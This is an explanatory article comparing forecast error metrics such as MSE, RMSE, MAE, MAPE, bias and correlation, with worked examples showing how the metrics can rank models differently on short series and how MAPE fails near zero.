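# Choosing error metrics to compare forecasts: MAPE, RMSE, MSE and correlation, and their pitfalls on short series

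## Forecasts, errors and the measures in common use

Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written largely by meteorologists, lists three reasons for doing it, which are to monitor how good forecasts are, to find out what is going wrong with them, and to decide which of several forecasting systems is better. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing between systems. Each system produces one error per forecast, and because long lists of errors are hard to rank by eye, analysts use a formula to reduce each list to a single number. The formula is called an error measure, accuracy measure or metric. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) sorts more than 40 of them into a typology. Two sensible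 measures can put different models first, and on a short series, such as a few dozen annual figures, one odd year may be enough to cause this.

### Terms, and a small example

A point forecast is a single number given in advance for a quantity that someone will later observe, whereas a probabilistic forecast gives a whole distribution of possible values. The value later observed is the actual, written *y*. The error is the actual minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines error this way, but JWGFVR subtract the actual from the forecast, which reverses the sign. Readers of a published average error therefore have to check which convention it uses.

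The horizon, *h*, is the number of periods a forecast looks ahead, counted from the last value the forecaster knew. A forecast of next year's figure from this year's data has a horizon of one. Combining errors from very different horizons works poorly. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that short-term movements may dominate a forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant to one 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most.

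The simplest forecast is the naive forecast, also called "persistence" or "no-change", which sets the next value equal to the last one observed. It takes almost no work and is harder to beat than it looks. If a series is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a fresh random shock centred on zero, no method can do better except by luck. Real annual data can come close to this. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, cites a 1984 study in which Schnaars forecast 98 annual series of consumer-product sales up to five years ahead. The naive forecast was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods tried.

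The following invented example compares forecasts from two models and the naive method with eight annual actuals. All forecasts are made one year ahead, and the unit is arbitrary. The first naive forecast is 11 because the actual in the year before the table begins was 11.

| Year | Actual | Model A | Model B | Naive | Error of A | Error of B | Error of naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 11 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
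| 2 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 12 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 18 | 17 | 13 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

### Why fit to past data is not forecast accuracy

The table is worth analysing only if each forecast was made before its actual was known. A model fitted to all eight actuals can reproduce them without any ability to forecast. For example, exactly one polynomial of degree seven or less passes through all eight. Its error is zero in every year, so it is perfect by any measure of fit, but its value for year 9 is −190. Because it has as many adjustable coefficients as there are data points, the polynomial reproduces the random variation in the record along with any pattern, and that variation dominates its values beyond the data.

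Few people would forecast with that curve, but milder forms of the same problem are common, and Armstrong collected several examples. In 1945 Milton Friedman fitted a regression to data on alloys for turbine blades. It had a high R² (the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for) and passed the usual statistical checks. He used it to recommend two new alloys, which it predicted would last several hundred hours at high temperature. Both ruptured in under four. Elliott and Baier's 1979 models of interest rates are more relevant here because they forecast a time series. They fitted the past with an R² as high as .996, but their forecasts one month ahead were worse than the naive forecast. Mayer reviewed 99 comparisons published in economics journals between 1954 and 1975 and also concluded that fit was a poor guide to accuracy.

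A model's fit to past data can still give some evidence of how well it will forecast. In a 1990 study that Armstrong reports, Pant and Starbuck tested whether the methods that fitted best also forecast best, using 13 methods and the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 1982. Measured by MAPE, the rank correlation between fit and accuracy was .49 one period ahead and about .2 six periods ahead. Measured by RMSE, it was slightly negative at both horizons (both measures are defined below). The answer therefore depended on the metric. Armstrong concludes that a model that accounts for none of the past is unlikely to forecast well, but that among models that do fit, the quality of the fit is weak evidence of forecast accuracy.

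The remedy is to score forecasts on an evaluation sample, a set of periods whose values the forecaster did not use to make the forecasts. The number of periods, *n*, is 8 in the example. Analysts usually create the sample by holding back the end of the series. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* reports the statistician Rob Hyndman's advice to hold back about the last 20% of the observations, and at least as many periods as the longest horizon of interest. For a forty-year annual series, 20% is eight years. If the series is too short to spare that many, forecasters use a rolling origin, moving the forecast date forward a year at a time and making new forecasts at each step.

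A hold-out test can fail through leakage, when information from the held-back years reaches the model. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this happens when an analyst smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it. Some critics of the M-competition objected to any test on events that had already happened. The organiser, Spyros Makridakis, responded by running a second competition in real time, and its findings resembled those of the first. A careful hold-out therefore seems a fair substitute for waiting for new data when the method is mechanical. It seems less suitable for testing expert judgement, because experts cannot easily forget how things turned out.

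### The six measures

In this section, *f* is the forecast, *y* is the observed value, and *e* = *y* − *f* is the error. A bar denotes an average over the evaluation sample, and each sum runs over the *n* periods in that sample.

| Measure | Formula | Units | Range | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, mean squared error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2$ | square of the data's units | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |
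| RMSE, root mean squared error | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2}$ | the data's units | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |
| MAE, mean absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert e_t\rvert$ | the data's units | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |
| MAPE, mean absolute percentage error | $\frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{\lvert e_t\rvert}{\lvert y_t\rvert}$ | per cent | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |
| Bias, the mean error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t$ | the data's units | no limit either way | 0 |
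| Correlation, r | $\frac{\sum (f_t-\bar f)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (f_t-\bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_t-\bar y)^2}}$ | none | −1 to 1 | 1 |

MSE is awkward to interpret because its units are squared. If the forecast is a cost in dollars, the MSE is in what Botchkarev calls "squared dollars". RMSE, the square root of MSE, is in dollars again. On a single series the two measures always rank models in the same order, so reporting both adds no evidence about which model is more accurate.

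MAE and RMSE both measure the typical size of an error, but RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them. *Verification Statistics for Continuous Forecasts*, a training page from DTC, an American centre that tests weather models, compares two forecasters over six occasions. The first is two degrees too high every time. The second is three degrees too high on three occasions and exactly right on the other three. The first has the lower MSE (4 against 4.5), but the second has the lower MAE (1.5 against 2). Which forecaster is preferable depends on what the forecasts are for.

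Bias is the only one of the six that shows direction, but errors of opposite sign cancel. A model that is 5 too high one year and 5 too low the next has a bias of zero, so bias can't replace a measure of error size. Correlation measures how closely a plot of actuals against forecasts follows a straight line, and isn't calculated from the errors. Points close to any upward-sloping line give a high correlation, even if that line is far from the one on which forecast and actual are equal. JWGFVR note that forecasts with large errors can still have a good r.

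### The example scored

Model A's errors are −1, 1, −1, −4, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are seven ones and a 16, which add up to 23. Dividing by 8 gives an MSE of 2.875, and the square root of that, 1.70, is the RMSE. The remaining values are calculated in the same way with the other formulas.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Naive | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2.875 | 13.0 | 21.4 | A |
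| RMSE | 1.70 | 3.61 | 4.62 | A |
| MAE | 1.375 | 3.25 | 3.875 | A |
| MAPE | 57.6% | 26.2% | 126.7% | B |
| Bias | −0.375 | 3.25 | 0.875 | A |
| r | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.523 | B |

Both models beat the naive forecast on every measure except bias, where B does worse. A is better than B on some measures and worse on others, which is strange given the yearly figures. Model A is within 1 of the actual in seven years out of eight and misses badly once, in year 4. Model B is exactly right in year 4 and too low in all the others, by between 2 and 5. Because it is never too high, its bias and its MAE are the same number. Over the eight years the actuals total 88 and B's forecasts total 62. A planner who had ordered supplies using B's forecasts would have run short seven times. Yet B has less than half of A's MAPE, because one year with an actual of 1 dominates that average. B also has the higher correlation,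 because a shortfall that follows a regular pattern does not lower r.

The difference in r is tiny, and eight years of data are very little evidence for either model. Still, someone who saw only MAPE and r would choose B, while someone who saw only RMSE and MAE would choose A, and both would be following ordinary practice.

The measures rank the two models differently partly because they describe different things. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose scheme JWGFVR set out, distinguished several aspects of forecast quality. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to actuals. Association is the strength of the linear relation between them. Bias is the difference between their averages, and skill is accuracy relative to a reference such as the naive forecast. By these definitions, A is more accurate and less biased, while B has very slightly stronger association. MAPE fits the scheme less neatly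 because it measures closeness in proportion to each year's actual, and by that measure B is closer.

The choice of metric also changed the ranking in *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study of Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 and several classical methods. On one type of series, the seasonal naive forecast ranked first by MAPE, but a standard statistical model ranked first by an error measure scaled by a benchmark on all but the shortest series.

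### Who uses which

The choice of measure differs by field. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals and found 208 papers that scored forecasts with an average of this kind. Of these, 177 used squared error (as MSE or RMSE), 51 used absolute error and 17 used percentage error, with some papers using more than one. In the four meteorology journals, 98 of 109 papers used squared error and only two used percentage error. In the two specialist forecasting journals, 44 of 57 papers used squared error, 23 used absolute error and 13 used percentage error.

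Businesses went another way. The figures below, from four surveys that Gneiting compiled, give the percentage of respondents who used each type of error.

| Survey | Squared | Absolute | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10 | 25 | 52 |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6 | 20 | 45 |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9 | 36 | 44 |

These surveys are old, and the figures in the first row are uncertain. Botchkarev gives 34, 18 and 15 for the same 1982 survey, while Armstrong, who helped to run it, reports that 48% of the academics and 33% of the practitioners preferred RMSE. The surveys also asked different people in different ways. Still, the shift towards percentage errors between 1982 and 1995 is too large to be an artefact of tabulation. Gneiting suggests that these measures are popular because businesses mostly forecast demand,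 sales and costs, which cannot be negative, so a percentage usually makes sense. Teaching probably helped too, as Hyndman and Koehler, who oppose the practice, observed in 2006 that most textbooks recommended MAPE.

There is no consensus on the best metric, as Cerqueira (2025) notes in *ModelRadar*. *Data-driven models for production forecasting and decision supporting in petroleum reservoirs* (2025) names MAPE and RMSE as the most common measures in research on oil-reservoir production. Machine-learning papers lean towards MSE and MAE, but they describe different sets of measures as standard, even for the same data. On PEMS, a much-used collection of road-traffic data, *TimeRecipe* (2025) reports MSE and MAE and calls them common metrics, while *MSAR* (2026) reports MAE, MAPE and RMSE and calls that standard practice. *Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) reports MSE, MAE,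 RMSE, MAPE, R² and correlation side by side, but leaves the reader to decide what to do when they disagree.

There are five competing views on how to measure forecast error. The first is that squared error is the right default, because large misses do disproportionate harm. The second is that errors should be percentages, because a miss of 3 matters more when the actual value is 10 than when it is 1,000. The third is that correlation is best, because it matters most whether forecasts rise and fall with the actual values, and one can correct a steady offset afterwards. The fourth is that an error figure means little until one divides it by the error of a benchmark such as the naive forecast. The fifth, Gneiting's, is that one should first decide what the point forecast is meant to state, such as the mean or median of the possible outcomes, and let that determine the formula.

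## The case for squared error: MSE and RMSE

Squared error suits a forecaster when doubling a miss more than doubles the loss. Suppose a water company can cover a shortfall of 1 from its reserve, but has to buy water at a high price for a shortfall of 4 and ration it for a shortfall of 8. Squaring gives these misses weights of 1, 16 and 64. Real costs rarely follow a square exactly, and they are often lopsided. A surplus of 8 may cost the company almost nothing, but squaring gives it the same weight as a shortfall of 8. Squared error still reflects the company's losses better than MAE, which treats one miss of 8 as equal to eight misses of 1.

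Squared error also matches the way analysts fit many forecasting models, which is to choose the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on past data. Squared error is convenient to minimise because it changes smoothly, whereas absolute error has a kink at zero that complicates the calculus. Scoring these models' forecasts by MSE applies the same criterion to fitting and evaluation, and a mismatch between the two can bias a comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank methods by MAE after training only the proposed method on absolute error and every rival on squared error. However, according to Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?*, the choice of measure should depend on the problem the forecast is for, regardless of how the model was fitted. Least-squares fitting is therefore a reason to treat competing models alike, but not a reason to use MSE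 when the user's losses don't grow with the square of the error.

### Bias and variance

MSE splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum (e_t-\bar e)^2$$

The first part is the square of the bias, and the second is the variance of the errors, or their average squared distance from their mean. The split works because each error equals the mean error plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum produces a cross term for each year, and the cross terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero.

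| | Bias squared | Variance of errors | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.14 | 2.73 | 2.875 |
| Model B | 10.56 | 2.44 | 13.0 |
| Naive | 0.77 | 20.61 | 21.4 |

In the running example, bias accounts for 81% of model B's squared error and 5% of model A's. If B's forecasts had all been 3.25 higher, its MSE would have been 2.44, slightly lower than A's. Nobody could have known the size of that correction in advance, so A still made the better forecasts. But whoever maintains B now knows to correct its bias first, which they could not have learned from its MAE of 3.25 alone.

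MAE has no equally simple split. Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, acknowledge that this partly explains why squared measures persist. They propose an alternative that divides each absolute error among overall bias, a tendency to flatten or exaggerate highs and lows, and scatter. They applied it to a tree-ring reconstruction of the Upper Colorado River's annual flow, where the MAE was 2.12 billion cubic metres. About 34% of that came from flattening or exaggerating highs and lows, chiefly from reconstructed flows that were too low in wet years.

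Robeson and Willmott also object to an older way of splitting MSE into error that follows a regression line and scatter around the line. In their six-point example, one prediction is exactly right, yet it adds 3.9 to the sum for each part, and those sums are only 14.2 and 15.8. The complaint is fair, but their own split has a similar oddity. The predictions in that example are 1 too low on average, yet the bias component is only 0.67. They acknowledge that their method shrinks bias in this way, and advise reporting the mean error as well.

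### When MSE and RMSE disagree

MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order on a single series, but their rankings can differ once an analyst averages each metric over several series. Suppose models X and Y each forecast two series of equal length, in the same units.

| | MSE, series 1 | MSE, series 2 | Mean MSE | Mean RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 49 | 25 | 4 |
| Model Y | 16 | 25 | 20.5 | 4.5 |

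Y has the lower mean MSE, but X has the lower mean RMSE. X did very well on the first series and badly on the second. Averaging the MSEs amounts to pooling all the errors, so it keeps the full penalty for the bad series. Taking roots before averaging reduces the 49 to 7, so large errors still get extra weight within each series, but a bad series no longer gets extra weight relative to a good one.

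An analyst can also average the MSEs and then take the root. That gives 5.0 for X and 4.5 for Y, so Y again has the lower error. Two papers can therefore both report an "average RMSE" but compute it differently. The same ambiguity arises when someone averages over horizons or over the forecast dates of a rolling origin, so a report should state whether the averaging or the root came first.

### How much one large error counts

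Suppose two forecasters make four forecasts each. The first misses by 3 every time. The second is exactly right three times and misses by 8 once.

| Errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 4 |

The second forecaster is better by MAE and worse by RMSE because RMSE also depends on how much the absolute errors vary. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* gives the identity that RMSE squared equals MAE squared plus the variance of the absolute errors. For the first forecaster that variance is zero, so RMSE equals MAE. For the second it is 12, so RMSE is the square root of 4 + 12, which is 4. RMSE is therefore never below MAE for the same equally weighted errors, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) also states. It also never exceeds MAE times the square root of *n*, a limit it reaches when a single period contains all the error, as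 the second forecaster's does.

In the running example, year 4 accounts for 16 of model A's 23 units of squared error (70%), but only 4 of its 11 units of absolute error (36%). A beats B comfortably on both measures. But if A had missed year 4 by 10 instead of 4, B would have had the lower RMSE, despite being less accurate in every other year. A would have kept its lead on MAE until the miss passed 19. With eight annual errors, a ranking by RMSE can depend on a single year, and so can the result of a significance test built on squared errors.

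### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Statisticians have argued over squared and absolute errors since the eighteenth century. Willmott and Matsuura (2005) revived the argument in the earth sciences with *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, which called RMSE an "inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error" and recommended MAE instead. They objected that RMSE depends on how much the error sizes vary and on the square root of the number of errors, as well as on the average error size. In one example, sets of four errors all had an MAE of 2, but their RMSE ranged from 2 to 4.

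Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, answered that this proves only that the two measures differ, since MAE can also vary while RMSE stays fixed. They are right. The point about sample size is also weaker than it sounds, because only the upper limit on RMSE rises with the square root of *n*. When Chai and Draxler drew artificial errors from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, RMSE settled at 1.00 and MAE at 0.80 as the sample grew to a million. Larger samples of real data may well contain more extreme values, but this doesn't affect a comparison between two models scored on the same years, because both have the same *n*.

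Willmott and Matsuura do establish that RMSE is not the average error. Model A's forecasts were off by 1.375 on average, so anyone who reads its RMSE of 1.70 as the average overstates its errors. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) argue in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, an article in the magazine Eos, that this misreading probably leads policy makers to underrate climate models when they see the RMSEs in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also endorse Armstrong's advice not to use RMSE, though they allow an exception where the distribution of the errors is known or safe to assume.

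That exception is the centre of Chai and Draxler's defence. If errors are unbiased and roughly normal, RMSE estimates their standard deviation, and about two-thirds of errors should fall within one standard deviation of zero. A single number then describes the whole spread. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, supplies the theory that he thinks both camps left out. For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the probability density of the observed errors is

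$$\log L = -n\log\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum e_t^2$$

For a given σ, only the last term depends on the forecasts, so the model with the smallest sum of squared errors makes the observations most probable. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, which makes large errors more probable. Its formula contains the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors, so under this distribution the model with the lowest MAE makes the observations most probable. Hodson concludes that neither measure is inherently better, since squared error is optimal when errors are normal and MAE is optimal when they follow a Laplace distribution.

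This result is of limited help with a short series. Hodson suggests weighing the two measures by how probable the errors are under each distribution. Model A's eight errors are about 1.7 times as probable under the normal distribution as under the Laplace, using the best-fitting spread for each. That is hardly any evidence either way, and the calculation assumes that errors in successive years are independent, which they often are not. The argument also omits the consequences of errors, which give the water company reason to care about squared error even if its errors are far from normal.

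Chai and Draxler are themselves cautious about small samples. In five simulated samples of four errors each, RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 around a true value of 1. With ten errors per sample, it ranged from 0.81 to 1.10. MAE, with a true value of 0.80, ranged from 0.57 to 1.33 with four errors and from 0.65 to 0.89 with ten. For samples this small, they advise printing the individual errors, which is easy to do for eight years.

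Their treatment of outliers is less convincing. They suggest that it may be justifiable to discard errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, especially in a small sample. Model A's error in year 4 is nowhere near that extreme, but dropping it would cut A's MSE from 2.875 to 1 and leave out the one year in which the model failed. Hodson describes an older solution, which is to use absolute error. When Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error was optimal for normal errors, he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often did better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers. Hodson accepts that MAE is more robust in this sense, but points out that statisticians have since found even more robust measures.

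MAE can mislead as well. Modern Forecasting simulated a product that sells nothing in about 60% of periods and roughly 30 units in the others, then compared a forecast of the past average with a constant forecast of zero over 50 periods.

| Forecast | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Past average | 15.4 | 265 |
| Always zero | 12.4 | 418 |

Forecasting that the product will never sell gives the lowest MAE, while forecasting its mean sales gives the lowest squared error. The mean would help a shopkeeper decide how much to stock over a year, whereas the zero forecast would not.

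Chai and Draxler do not claim that RMSE is better than MAE, and they recommend reporting several measures, including both. Hodson prefers to report only one when the evidence clearly favours it, because adding the other can then confuse readers. With only a few annual observations, the evidence is seldom that clear. Reporting both adds one column to the table, and readers who see a large gap between them can check for an unusual year.

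### Units, and series of different size

Changing a series from dollars to thousands of dollars divides its RMSE by 1,000 and its MSE by a million. This doesn't affect how models rank on a single series, because every model's score changes in the same proportion. Across series of different sizes, scale can determine which model ranks first, as in this invented example with one series near 1,000 and another near 10.

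| | RMSE, large series | RMSE, small series | Mean RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Model Q | 45 | 5 | 25.0 |

Q wins, although it is only 10% better on the large series and five times worse on the small one. If the large series is recorded in thousands, the means become 0.53 for P and 2.52 for Q, so P wins easily even though the forecasts are the same.

Hewamalage and colleagues note that letting large series dominate is sometimes right, for instance when all the series are sales in dollars and the user cares about total dollars. Otherwise, they suggest computing RMSE for each series and averaging the models' ranks. Ranks don't depend on units, but they discard the size of the differences, so a model that wins narrowly on every series but one still comes first even if it does disastrously on that one.

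A similar imbalance can occur within one growing series. If every forecast is 10% too low while the series climbs from 10 to 100, the errors grow from 1 to 10, and squaring them makes the last year count a hundred times as much as the first. Taking logarithms of forecasts and actuals before scoring gives each of those years the same error. Hodson recommends such transformations for some data but warns about values at or near zero. On a log scale, the distance from 0.001 to 1 equals the distance from 1 to 1,000.

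### Dividing by the mean or the range

The usual fix is to divide RMSE by some measure of the data's scale. Botchkarev lists three versions of this normalised RMSE, which divide by the mean, the range (highest minus lowest) or the standard deviation of the actuals. Some fields grade the result. *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) divides by the mean of the test data and reproduces a grading system in which a ratio below 0.10 is excellent, 0.10 to 0.20 good, 0.20 to 0.30 fair, and above 0.30 poor. Model A, at 0.15, would be rated good, and model B, at 0.33, poor.

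A trend makes such grades unreliable. If a series starts at 10 and rises by exactly 5 a year for forty years, the naive forecast is 5 too low every year, so its RMSE is always 5.

| Evaluation sample | RMSE | Divided by mean | Divided by range | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–8 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Years 33–40 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Years 1–40 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

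Dividing the RMSE by the mean moves the same forecast from "good" to "excellent" only because the series has grown. The forecast is poor in both periods, since anyone who had noticed the trend could have added 5 and been exactly right. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation removes the effect of the level but makes the score depend on the length of the sample. The ratios over forty years are about a fifth of those over eight. The range also depends on only two observations. In the running example it is 17, but without year 4 it would be 10.

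The mean also depends on where the scale's zero is. An RMSE of 2 degrees is 20% of a mean temperature of 10 °C, but 0.7% of the same temperature in kelvins.

None of these divisors changes the ranking of models scored on the same years of one series, because every model's RMSE is divided by the same number. They matter when a reader compares scores across series, periods or papers. For series that keep a steady level and have a natural zero, Modern Forecasting considers scaling by the mean reasonable. For trending series, it prefers scaling by the typical change from one period to the next, which is usually much steadier than the mean. In the example that change is 5, so the ratio is 1 in all three rows, correctly showing that the forecast is no better than repeating last year's value.

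## The case for percentage error, and what happens near zero

Dividing RMSE by one number for the whole sample works badly when a series grows. MAPE avoids this by dividing each error by that year's actual value. If every forecast is 10% too low, each year's error counts as 10%, whatever the level of the series. This suits users for whom a miss of 10 matters more when the actual value is 20 (a 50% error) than when it is 2,000 (a 0.5% error).

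A percentage also has no units, so analysts can average it over series of very different sizes. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, call RMSE unreliable for that purpose and report that five of the 1,001 series in the M-competition dominated the ranking of methods by RMSE. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, from the software company Blue Yonder, argues against MAPE but includes a good example in its favour. Suppose someone forecasts national income (GDP) to guide policies that should serve large and small countries equally well. US GDP is about $25 trillion and Tuvalu's is about $66 million.

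| | Error, US | Error, Tuvalu | Total error in dollars | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3% | 200% | about 750 billion | 101.5% |
| Second model | 4% | 10% | about 1,000 billion | 7% |

The first model has the smaller error in dollars, but its forecast for Tuvalu is useless. The second has the lower MAPE and is the right choice for anyone who cares equally about both countries.

MAPE's other advantage is that it is easy to understand. *Time to Retire the MAPE* (Tichy, 2023) says that researchers and most practitioners have known its flaws for years, and that it remains in use largely because managers and executives find it easy to interpret. Blue Yonder cites a 2018 Gartner survey that found MAPE was the most popular measure in sales and operations planning. *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* (Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz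 Palacios) also credits simplicity and interpretability for MAPE's wide use. But as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, a MAPE of 1% does not by itself show whether the forecasts are good, since 1% may be a poor result for a series that hardly moves.

Measuring errors as percentages can also give them the wrong weight for the user. In another of Blue Yonder's examples, a shop forecasts sales of 91.8 bottles of water and sells 108, and forecasts 1.9 cans of tuna and sells one. The percentage errors are 15% and 90%, but the shop was 16 bottles short of water and had less than one can of tuna too many. Small counts also vary more in proportion to their size. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, their standard deviation is the square root of their mean. That is 32% of the mean for a product that sells 10 a day and 1% for one that sells 10,000,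 so even the best possible forecast has a high MAPE on the slow seller. Hewamalage and colleagues add that MAPE understates missed peaks, for instance in electricity demand, because it divides the error by a large actual value.

MAPE works when the quantity is always positive, zero means there is none of it, and no actual value is small compared with the typical error. The running example meets these conditions in every year except year 4. Over the other seven years, MAPE is 8.7% for model A and 29.9% for model B, so A is better by MAPE as well as by MAE and RMSE. When year 4 is included, B has the lower MAPE.

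### One small actual

Model A forecast 5 for year 4, and the actual value was 1. In the table below, every forecast stays the same and only that actual value gets smaller.

| Actual in year 4 | A's miss that year | Percentage error that year | A's MAE | A's MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400% | 1.38 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 900% | 1.44 | 120% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4,900% | 1.49 | 620% |

The miss grows by less than a quarter, but MAPE grows almost elevenfold. The other seven years contribute 7.6 percentage points to the MAPE in every row, so nearly all of the 620% comes from dividing 4.9 by 0.1. Model B has the same problem on a smaller scale. It forecast 1 for year 4, so an actual of 0.1 would have meant a miss of 0.9, which is small for a series that usually runs between 8 and 18. Its MAPE would still have risen from 26% to 139%.

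### Why a longer record does not help

An average usually settles as the sample grows, but MAPE may not. Suppose the forecast *f* is positive and the actual can fall arbitrarily close to zero, with a probability density of about *c* there. When *y* is tiny, the error as a proportion of the actual is about *f*/*y*. Actuals between two small values, ε and δ, therefore add roughly this much to the expected proportional error:

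$$\int_\varepsilon^\delta \frac{f}{y}\,c\,dy = cf\,\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

As ε approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, so the expected percentage error is infinite. Actual values near zero are rare, but their percentage errors grow as fast as their probability shrinks. The expectation is still finite if the forecast is exactly zero, because the error is then always 100%, or if the distribution makes values near zero improbable enough, as the lognormal does.

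In a real sample with no exact zeros, the MAPE is finite, but the smallest actual can largely determine it. This can happen, for example, when actuals are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 and the forecast is always 10.

| Number of forecasts | Smallest actual, on average | Percentage error for that actual | Points it adds to MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.2 | 4,900% | 49 |
| 999 | 0.02 | 49,900% | 50 |
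| 9,999 | 0.002 | 499,900% | 50 |

Even in a sample of nearly ten thousand, a single observation adds 50 points to the MAPE. In about one sample in ten, the smallest actual is less than a tenth of the value in the table, and it adds 500 points or more. A larger sample gives each observation less weight, but its smallest actual also tends to be smaller, and the two effects cancel out.

Rounding hides this problem but doesn't solve it. If values are recorded to one decimal place, the smallest non-zero value is 0.1, which limits how large a percentage error can become. The MAPE then depends on how precisely the values were recorded.

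### Zeros, negative values and arbitrary scales

If the actual in year 4 had been exactly 0, A's MAPE would have been undefined. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) reports that many commercial packages still give a figure by leaving out the periods with zeros. Such a package would give A a MAPE of 620% if the actual were 0.1 but 8.7% if it were 0, because it would leave out A's worst forecast. With the zero, A would again rank ahead of B.

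Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, argues that the treatment of zeros affects both the MAPE and which forecast scores best on it. In Blue Yonder's simulation of a supermarket, one product sells on average once in 100 days. If we leave out the days without sales, a forecast of 0.01 a day, the correct average, has a MAPE of 99%, while a forecast of one a day has a MAPE of 0.25%, because nearly every remaining day has exactly one sale. A shop that ordered one a day would order 100 times as many as it sells. Giving every zero an error of 100% is no better, since forecasts of 1.7 and 17,000 would then count as equally wrong on a day with no sales.

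Such data are common. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* tests four simple forecasting methods on three real series, and many of the measures it calculates are infinite or undefined. The series are monthly sales of a lubricant, monthly stock returns for Disney, and one from the M3-competition, a successor to the M-competition. The first two contain exact zeros, and some of the Disney returns are negative. The M3 series repeats the same value in consecutive periods, so the naive forecast has an error of zero there, and measures that divide by that error break down. This problem does not affect MAPE. Of the measures Hyndman and Koehler tabulated, only MASE, which divides by the naive forecast's average error on the fitting data, was usable for all three series.

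*Foundation or Formula?* simulated 800 series of intermittent demand, in which most periods have no sales. Each period had a 30% chance of a sale. MAPE was undefined for all 800, as expected, because it requires a sale in all 12 evaluation periods, and the chance of that is about one in two million. The other series had levels well above zero, which the researchers ensured by adjusting the settings of two types before forecasting. Using MAPE alone, they could have drawn no conclusions about intermittent demand.

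Annual totals are less often zero than monthly ones, but annual growth rates, profits and trade balances regularly come close to zero or change sign. Suppose an economy's output was forecast to rise from 100 to 101 but rose only to 100.1. The percentage error for output is 0.9%. For growth, the forecast was 1% and the actual figure was 0.1%, so the percentage error is 900%. The choice between levels and growth rates can therefore affect the MAPE more than the quality of the forecast does.

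Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find machine-learning papers that apply MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, apparently because their writers think it is an all-purpose measure. Dividing by the absolute value of a negative actual keeps the result positive, but the percentage loses its usual meaning. A forecast that is wrong by 2 has an error of 200% if it predicts a profit of 1 and the result is a loss of 1, but only 2% if it predicts a loss of 98 and the result is a loss of 100.

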